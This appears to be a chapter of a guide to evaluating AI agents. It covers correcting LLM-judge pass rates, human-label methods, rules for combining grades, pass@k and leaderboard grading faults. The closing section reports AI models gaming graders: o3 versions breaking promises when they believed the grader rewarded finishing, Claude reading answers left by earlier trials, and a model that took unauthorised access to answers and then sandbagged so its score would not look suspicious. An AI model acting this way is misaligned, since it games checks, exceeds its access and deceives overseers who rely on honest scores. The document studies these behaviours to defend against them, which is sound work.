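With q = 0.80, a = 0.95 and b = 0.70, p is 0.50 / 0.65, or 0.77.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges and show which way the raw pass rate errs. The raw rate is right only where the two kinds of mistake cancel, at p = (1 − b) / (2 − a − b), which is 86% for this judge. It is too high for agents below that level and too low for agents above it. Real differences between agents also shrink, because the judge's mistakes multiply each difference by a + b − 1. Two agents that are 10 points apart appear only 6.5 points apart.

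The rates a and b are easy to get wrong after a stratified check. In the sample of 120, people found 57 good trials, of which the judge had passed 54 (a = 95%), and 63 bad ones, of which it had failed 57 (b = 90%). With those rates, the formula gives a true pass rate of 94%, which is further from the correct 81.5% than the judge's raw 90%. The rates are wrong because the judge's fails make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all trials. Weighting the sample to match the full 1,000 trials gives an estimated 815 good trials, of which the judge passed 810, and 185 bad ones, of which it failed 95. So a is 99%, b is 51%, and the formula again gives 81.5%. A judge can therefore be right about 90% of the trials it passes and still miss about half of the failures.

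### When labels alone do better

The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because a and b are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + p² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

where n is the number of trials the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good trials among those that people labelled. They add small adjustments for small samples. In their simulations, with 1,000 judged trials and 200 labelled ones, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals computed from the raw pass rate almost never did.

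Suppose the judge with a pass rate of 80% graded 1,000 trials, and people labelled 200 others drawn at random, finding about 154 good and 46 bad. The formula gives 77% with a margin of 7.3 points. Using the 200 human labels alone gives the same estimate with a margin of only 5.8 points. The formula has a wider margin because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and not as direct evidence of how many trials are good.

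Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged trials. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad trials has to be right more than 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the correction helps only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

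The formula can still be worth using despite this, because it works even when the labels come from trials with a different success rate, such as last month's easier tasks, as long as the judge passes the same share of good trials and the same share of bad trials in both sets. Counting last month's labels alone would only give last month's pass rate.

### A judge too weak to correct

The formula divides by a + b − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. As J approaches 0, small errors in q produce large errors in p.

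Im's small judge on τ²-bench is an extreme case. People considered 56.8% of the trials successful. The judge wrongly failed 1.8% of all trials and wrongly passed 39.9%. That makes a equal to 1 − 0.018/0.568, or about 0.97, and b equal to 1 − 0.399/0.432, or about 0.08. J is only 0.045, so a change of two points in the judge's pass rate moves the corrected rate by 0.02 / 0.045, or about 45 points.

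With the weighted figures, the judge's pass rate is 94.9%, and the formula gives a corrected rate of 56.8%, as expected. A judge's pass rate of 92.9% would have given a corrected rate of 12%, and 96.9% would have given 102%, which is impossible. A two-point difference can arise by chance in a few hundred trials. The estimate of b is also uncertain because it is based on about 50 failed trials. If b were 0.05 instead of 0.076, the corrected rate would be negative.

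A pass from this judge provides almost no information, and no formula can recover what is missing. The evaluator has to give the judge better evidence, replace it or rely on the human labels.

### Comparing two agents

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every agent. Suppose the shop's old and new agents both succeed in 70% of trials. The judge passes 95% of either agent's successful trials. It rejects 70% of the old agent's failed trials but only 50% of the new agent's, because the new agent writes more convincing messages when it fails.

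| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70% | 70% |
| Judge's pass rate | 75.5% | 81.5% |
| Corrected with the old agent's error rates | 70% | 79% |

The raw grades show a false improvement of 6 points, and the correction enlarges it to 9 because it divides every difference by J, whether the difference comes from the agents or the judge. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index had a similar problem because its threshold suited only older agents.

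Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which the correction made the estimate much worse. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and two larger models judged the answers. The table gives Gemma 3's lead in percentage points.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
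| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Human labels for each model (PPI++, described below) | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw grades and the shared correction both gave the wrong winner, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Human labels could have given a warning, because with Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

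Such a warning doesn't always appear. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost exactly equal, the measured values of J were compatible with no difference between the models. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, again with intervals that excluded zero. These were exam answers rather than agents' trials, but agents' transcripts contain even more things besides correctness that can influence a judge's grade.

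Fiedler recommends labelling some of each model's work and reporting a, b and J for each model with confidence intervals. Anyone who uses the same error rates for several models should say so and justify it. If J is low or differs clearly between models, the report should make a weaker claim rather than rely on whichever estimator gives the most pleasing result.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still lead to false discoveries. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that ran significance tests directly on judges' scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false discovery was highest where agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one side becomes statistically significant. In one demonstration, scores from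 a real judge with "substantial agreement" showed a highly significant difference where none existed.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to combine a few labels with many automated grades without assuming anything about the judge's errors. For a pass rate, the estimate is

judge's pass rate on the unlabelled trials + (people's pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the labelled trials).

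Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 unlabelled trials. On 200 labelled trials, it passes 82% and people pass 78%. Its pass rate there is 4 points too high, so the estimated pass rate after correction is 80 − 4 = 76%.

The same sum can start from the labels. People passed 78% of the labelled trials, but the judge's grades suggest that those trials went slightly better than the rest (82% against 80%), so the estimate drops by 2 points to 76%. A poor judge's grades are a bad guide to how the two sets differ, and adjusting for them in full can make the estimate less precise than labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore applies only part of the adjustment:

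people's pass rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled trials − judge's rate on labelled trials).

For pass-or-fail grades, Fiedler gives the best λ as approximately p(1 − p) × J / (q(1 − q)). For the judge with a = 0.95 and b = 0.70, λ is 0.72 and the estimate becomes 78 − 0.72 × 2, or 76.6%. For a useless judge, λ is 0, so the estimate from the human labels doesn't change.

With 200 random labels and 1,000 other trials graded by this judge, the methods have these margins of error:

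| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±7.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.6 points |

With the judge's grades added, 200 human labels are about as informative as 320 labels alone. How much a judge helps depends on the squared correlation between its grades and people's, which is 0.47 here. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using at 0.4 or more and too poor below 0.2. Im's small judge has a squared correlation of about 0.01, so adding its grades to 200 labels would provide roughly as much information as two more labels. Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies this kind of correction to nine common significance tests and does not report results from fewer than 15 labels.

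*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. If the judge's grades carry no information, the study needs as many labels as it would without a judge. Treating the judge's grades as human labels makes the planned study too small.

The method has two main requirements. The labelled trials should be a random sample of the trials in question, so each new agent needs fresh labels. With labels from another agent, the only way to remove the bias is to set λ to 1/J, and Fiedler shows that this turns the method back into the correction formula, which is just as sensitive to a weak judge. The judge's grades must also be independent of the labels, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out. Labels used to tune the judge's prompt can't also be used to measure its bias.

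A better judge reduces the number of human labels needed but doesn't eliminate the need for them. For rankings built from human votes on pairs of models, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if people almost stop voting on a pair, the estimate of which model wins can't keep improving at the usual rate, even with a judge. The proof assumes that people's preferences vary, as they do in practice.

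### Could the judge replace one of the reviewers?

All of these methods treat human labels as the truth. Where reviewers often disagree, as with the tone of a refusal, it can be more useful to check whether the judge differs from them more than they differ from each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a statistical test for this, which requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items.

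The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge's grades or that person's are closer to those of the remaining people. Suppose managers A and B and the judge grade a trial as a pass, and manager C grades it as a fail. With C left out, the judge agrees with both A and B, and C agrees with neither, so the judge does better. With A left out, the judge and A both agree with B and disagree with C, and this tie counts in favour of both the judge and A.

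For each person, this gives the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly greater than the person's share minus an allowance ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing a more expensive person saves more money. The judge qualifies if it beats at least half of the people after a correction for running several tests.

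With this allowance, a judge can qualify while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the allowance is largest when those people are experts. This may suit a company that wants to save money, but it is a poor standard for a safety check. A qualifying judge's bias can also be larger than the difference between two agents, so comparing the agents still requires correcting for that bias.

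On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested qualified when given a suitable prompt. Results often differed by criterion within a dataset. On images of skin lesions, every model tested qualified for questions about colour, but the models did poorly on questions about shape. A judge therefore has to qualify for each criterion separately.

### Judges that qualified only on human-written work

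*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a benchmark of German legal reasoning. Five reviewers graded 45 solutions to exam cases, and each solution received three blind reviews. People wrote 15 of the solutions alone and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. The reviewers often disagreed, and the highest and lowest grades for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

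On human-written solutions, two of the six judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7, qualified by each beating three of the five reviewers. On model-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini beat none of the reviewers, and the winning rate fell for all six judges. The correlation between judge and human grades also dropped, from 0.76 to 0.64.

Some of this drop may be due to the small samples. Each reviewer graded about nine of the 15 model-written solutions, far fewer than the recommended 50, and with so little data even a good judge would often fail to win significantly. The passes are uncertain too, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95. But the lower correlation suggests that model-written work was harder for the judges to grade, perhaps because fluent text hid gaps in the argument.

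Models produce all of an agent's trials, so a judge that passed its check on replies written by the shop's staff still needs to be checked on trials from the shop's agent.

### A version for changing groups of reviewers

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same three people label every item, which few teams can meet. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and measures agreement before and after. The judge qualifies if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for chance. About 100 items are often enough.

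The researchers tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges qualified in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. On one dataset that also had known correct answers, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people qualified, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

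The test becomes meaningless when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale like kappa's. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Below that, a team should rewrite its criteria or choose different reviewers before it considers replacing any reviewer.

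## Combining grades and keeping graders correct

A spot check tests one grader at a time, but most trials receive several grades. A developer deciding whether to release an agent needs one verdict per trial and one figure for the whole set of tasks. Both depend on how the evaluator combines the grades.

### One refund under three rules

Anthropic lists three ways to combine grades. A *binary* rule requires every grader to pass. A *weighted* rule requires the total of the weighted scores to reach a threshold. A *hybrid* rule mixes the two, for instance by requiring some checks and giving points for the rest.

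Suppose the kettle shop uses three code checks and five assertions about the conversation to grade the task in which a refund is due. In trial A, the agent never verifies the customer's identity but does everything else right. In trial B, it verifies her identity and issues the refund but ignores her annoyance.

| Check | Weight | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund is right | 30 | Pass | Pass |
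| Nothing else changed | 10 | Pass | Pass |
| The agent verified identity first | 20 | Fail | Pass |
| Every action it claimed really happened | 15 | Pass | Pass |
| It stated the amount and the card | 10 | Pass | Pass |
| It gave the right arrival time | 5 | Pass | Pass |
| It acknowledged the annoyance | 5 | Pass | Fail |
| It did not ask for the same details twice | 5 | Pass | Pass |
| **Binary: all eight must pass** | | Fail | Fail |
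| **Weighted: at least 80 points** | | Pass (80) | Pass (95) |
| **Hybrid: first four must pass, and the rest must earn 15 of 25 points** | | Fail | Pass (20) |

The weighted rule passes trial A, even though that agent would refund a thief. Raising the threshold to 85 would fail trial A, but an agent that falsely claimed to have emailed a receipt would still pass with a score of exactly 85. For one failed check to fail the whole trial, its weight must be greater than 100 minus the threshold. At a threshold of 80, that means more than 20 points, so at most four checks can be decisive, while a hybrid rule allows any number.

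The hybrid rule also prevents a generous score from the judge from making up for a failed code check. alokrm recommends the rule for that reason in *How to evaluate an AI agent when several answers can be correct*, and also recommends separating mandatory requirements from preferences. The earlier test for grading a step applies here too. A check should be required if the trial would count as a failure without what it checks for.

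### Partial credit

Under the binary rule, an agent that crashes at the first message gets the same zero as one that identifies the problem, verifies the customer and then fails to issue the refund. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because the second agent is clearly better. Without partial credit, a developer who has just fixed the verification step would see no improvement in the score.

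Partial credit can also reward doing nothing. An agent that never replies to the kettle customer changes nothing in the database, makes no false claims and asks for nothing twice. It also passes the weak identity check described earlier, so it scores 10 + 20 + 15 + 5 = 50 points out of 100.

If an agent that gives no response scores 50 points out of 100, the evaluator could award those points only when the agent has done the work they refer to. A quicker fix is to treat 50 as zero and rescale the higher scores, so that 80 points become (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 60%.

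An average of partial scores should be reported with the full-pass rate. Ten trials that each score 70% have the same average as seven perfect trials and three that score zero, but the full-pass rate is 0% in the first case and 70% in the second.

### Ten good assertions can make a poor test

False fails add up across assertions as they do across policy checks. If a trial must pass ten independent assertions and each accepts good work 98% of the time, only 82% of good trials pass (0.98¹⁰). For 95% to pass, each assertion would have to accept good work 99.5% of the time. The loss is smaller if the errors tend to fall on the same trials, and 98% of good trials pass if they always do.

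Allowing one failed assertion lets good trials pass again, but it also lets more faulty trials pass. The table is based on the assumption that a faulty trial has one real fault, which the relevant assertion catches 90% of the time.

| Rule | Good trials that pass | Faulty trials that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must pass | 82% | 8% |
| Any nine are enough | 98% | 85% |
| All ten, but a person decides trials with exactly one failed assertion | 98% | 8% |

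The last rule assumes that the person is always right, and it takes considerable work because the person reads 17% of the good trials and 77% of the faulty ones. Finding and rewriting the assertion that causes most of the false fails usually takes less work.

### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials raise the same problem again, one level up. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, independently each time, then

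pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent succeeds on 75% of trials, the chance that at least one of three trials succeeds (pass@3) is 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 42%. With eight trials, pass@k rises to almost 100% and pass^k falls to about 10%. Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. One success is enough only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, so pass@k suits a programmer with a good set of tests but not a customer with three conflicting answers.

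Both figures have to be calculated for each task separately and then averaged. Suppose an agent always succeeds at one task and succeeds half the time at another. Its average success rate is 75%, and its pass^3 is (1 + 0.125) / 2, or 56%. Cubing the average success rate would incorrectly give 42%.

Putting the observed success rate into the formula also gives a biased result when there are few trials. If c of n trials succeeded, a better estimate is the share of all possible groups of k trials that would have met the condition:

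pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k) and pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

With six successes in eight trials, this gives a pass^3 of 20/56, or 36%, where the simple formula gives 42%.

Variation between trials is large enough to justify using these measures. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54% of the variance in outcomes came from repeating the same agent configuration, and the rest came from changing the configuration.

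But repetition multiplies the grader's errors as well as the agent's. Here is what a grader that is wrong on 5% of trials, at random, would report for two extreme agents:

| Agent | Success rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 95% | Almost 100% | 66% |
| Never succeeds | 5% | 34% | Almost 0% |

If a grader wrongly fails 5% of correct attempts, a perfect agent passes all eight attempts only 66% of the time (0.95⁸), so its pass^8 makes it look unreliable. If the grader also wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, an agent that can't do the task at all gets at least one pass in eight attempts about a third of the time, which inflates its pass@8.

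Real grading errors are often not random. A test that rejects one valid approach rejects it every time, and if all the false fails fell on the same 5% of tasks, a perfect agent's pass^8 would be 95%. When seven of a task's eight trials get the same verdict, an evaluator can check whether the errors are random or systematic by reading the trial that differed and a few of the other seven.

### Tasks that should always pass

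Anthropic separates *capability* tasks, which agents mostly fail at first, from *regression* tasks, which agents could already do and should still be able to do after a change. When agents reach a high pass rate on capability tasks, those tasks can join the regression set. A capability set that every agent passes can no longer show improvement.

A regression set is expected to score close to 100%, so even a small grader error rate causes regular false alarms. With 200 tasks, one trial each and a false-fail rate of 1%, a perfect agent passes the whole set only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). Developers who see two or three unexplained failures after every change will soon ignore failures, including real ones. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the set and repair its graders. Anthropic found it worked best for a dedicated team to run the shared infrastructure while product teams and subject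 experts wrote most of the tasks.

### An agent graded half the time

A correct grader can also fail to run. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL had run nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks, both in Tool-Calling, a wrapper written for that benchmark, and in the Generalist, a general-purpose one. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. A reader could easily have concluded that a general-purpose agent does much worse on specialised work.

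τ-bench grades a trial only when the conversation formally ends. That happens when the agent calls a tool that closes the case, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited, so neither event occurred, and the software stored the trial as a failure. The benchmark had graded 98% of the Tool-Calling trials and 51% of the Generalist's.

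Liu replayed the Generalist's recorded actions and graded the missing trials under the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning any agent. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap closed.

That result is better evidence of an unfair comparison than of equal ability. Most of the new successes came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, and on τ-bench even an agent that does nothing can pass those tasks. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%, although it had made the required change itself in all 23 newly passed trials. It still trailed Tool-Calling with seven of the nine models, compared with eight before.

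Liu found two more faults in the same leaderboard. One was that the cost column counted some model calls twice. It showed exactly double the true usage in 70 of 134 runs and the correct usage in 46, so a run that cost $74.99 was listed at $149.98 alongside runs with accurate costs.

The other fault affects anyone who studies transcripts. τ-bench's grader replays the reference solution in the agent's own environment to work out the correct end state, and HAL saved those steps as the agent's. The grader's steps appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records the agent had called no tools, but its action list shows the complete correct sequence. A check that the agent verified identity before a refund could pass such a record because of the grader's steps.

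HAL's maintainers confirmed all three faults within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard. The stored numbers and records remain as they were.

### Re-grading old trials

When a benchmark's developers repair a grader, they can apply the new version to stored trials to keep old and new scores comparable. Liu did this with τ²-bench and found that it can change the results in unexpected ways:

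- The developers had announced a correction to the banking tasks, and warned that scores from before and after were not comparable. In Liu's re-grade, no passing trial became a failure. The correction still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth among 17 entries.
- A release that changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks carried no such warning. Applied to 800 older trials, it reversed 77 verdicts, some in each direction, and moved models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points.
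- On the telecom tasks, the re-grading program misread the type of four files and rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, and the program printed them as if nothing had gone wrong.

Revising a judge can also change the scores at a small company. Suppose the kettle shop's old agent scored 78%, and its new agent scores 84% with a judge whose prompt the shop has since revised. The evaluator regrades the old agent's stored trials with the revised judge and gets 83%, so the new agent is ahead by only about one point, and the other five came from the change in the judge. The shop can make this comparison only if it kept the database changes and tool results as well as the conversations. If it changes the judge model, it also needs to regrade the old trials, and then check the new judge against human labels.

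### Making the grader's faults visible

None of these faults produced an implausible number, so nobody could have detected them from the scores. Liu proposes checks that use information most evaluation software already has:

| Check | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Report the share of trials that the grader actually scored | "30% success, 51% graded" would have warned readers about the Generalist |
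| Count each model response once, and report how much the raw log exceeds that count | A ratio of exactly two points to double counting |
| Label each recorded action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's | Which steps the agent took |
| Name the version of the grader and of the tasks beside every score | Whether two scores came from the same test |
| Publish a before-and-after table for every re-grade, and stop the re-grade if too many replayed tool results differ from the originals | Which verdicts changed, and whether the environment was rebuilt correctly |
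| Store a list of known errors inside the archive of trials | Faults that a user who never visits the website would miss |

An ungraded trial should have its own status, separate from pass and fail, just as a judge's "unknown" verdict does.

Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the study can't show how common such faults are. Other leaderboards may have them too, because many interactive tests depend on how an agent ends its conversation, and parts of the software change at different times. Audits can also contain errors. Liu's first count of ungraded trials wrongly included 73 that the benchmark had graded, and Liu later published a correction.

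### What Hugging Face advises

In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, Ghosh (2026) treats openness as a way to keep an evaluation up to date. Developers who build on public tasks and tools can focus on subject knowledge and on checking the results, and outsiders can examine the method if its code is public.

PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a Hugging Face guide, describes a worked example in which an agent analyses light spectra from graphene samples. The agent has to fit a curve to each peak and report a ratio that indicates defects in the material. Before any model was tested, a script written to skip the fitting and read off the peak heights got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so a check of the fitted values was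 then added. The script is an example of the plausible wrong solution recommended earlier for testing a check, and it is worth rerunning whenever the grader changes.

The guide also advises developers to read transcripts as well as scores. One model, gpt-oss-120b, failed 13 trials. In 11 it produced no results file, and in the other two its fit was bad. Someone who saw only the score would have thought the model was poor at fitting curves.

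A record of versions should include the agent's wrapper and time limit. The guide cites an audit of Terminal-Bench in which the same OpenAI models scored up to 29.9 percentage points lower when the auditors changed the wrapper. The difference shrank when agents had more time.

Published questions can end up in training data, so the guide suggests keeping the questions private if necessary but publishing the evaluation software, the scoring method and the reasons for the task design. Liu's audit partly supports this approach, because it relied on published trials and code. However, publication had not prevented the faults, and anyone who reran the same code would have reproduced them.

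### Agents that aim at the grade

The grading mistakes described so far were accidents. An agent can also cause mistakes by producing whatever earns a high grade, whether or not it has done the work. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at Berkeley got perfect or near-perfect scores on seven of eight agent benchmarks without doing the tasks.

Training can unintentionally push a model in this direction. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned high grades. If the grader is always right, a model that tries to do the task and a model that tries to get high grades will behave identically, so the second is hard to detect.

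In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then worked on a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model ignored the grader's preferences, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing would have no reason to break more promises than the other copy.

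The team tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in one long run of reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Version | Documents imply that the grader rewards finishing | Documents imply that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely on average to follow the grader's supposed coding style preferences over those of users or developers. Training changed the results much less when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. This makes it less likely that the later models were simply more responsive to whatever the documents contained.

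These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe a released model. The trend in coding style also varied between evaluations. But the result is another reason not to assume that a grader's error rates on one agent apply to the next. Training against a grader makes its false passes more common, because they earn the same reward as real successes. A developer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the best grade also favors false passes, on a smaller scale.

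Safety tests are especially vulnerable to a model that optimizes for the grade, because it will behave well wherever it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour. Developers use these tests to decide whether a model is ready for release, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a claim about safety is only as sound as the evaluation that supports it.

Three precautions follow, and none of them requires knowing what the agent is aiming at.

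**The agent should not have access to the grader or its answers.** The grader should run on a separate machine and grade a copy of the outcome made after the agent has stopped. The agent should not be able to see reference answers, hidden tests or the judge's prompt. Each trial also needs a clean environment, because earlier attempts can contain answers. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by previous trials. The agent still needs to know the requirements, so the shop's agent should be told about the 30-day limit but not which dates the tests use.

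**Developers should hold some graders back from training.** If the shop tunes its agent against a judge, that judge's pass rate might rise from 70% to 88% while the pass rate from a second set of checks, not used for tuning, rises from 69% to 71%. Most of the apparent improvement would then be specific to the first judge. The second set should differ in kind, for example by using human labels or database checks, since another judge model might share the first one's weaknesses. The second set also stops being independent once developers choose prompts by its results.

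**Reviewers need to read successes as well as failures**, because every false pass is recorded as a success. A random sample of successes is better than a search for scores that look too good. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
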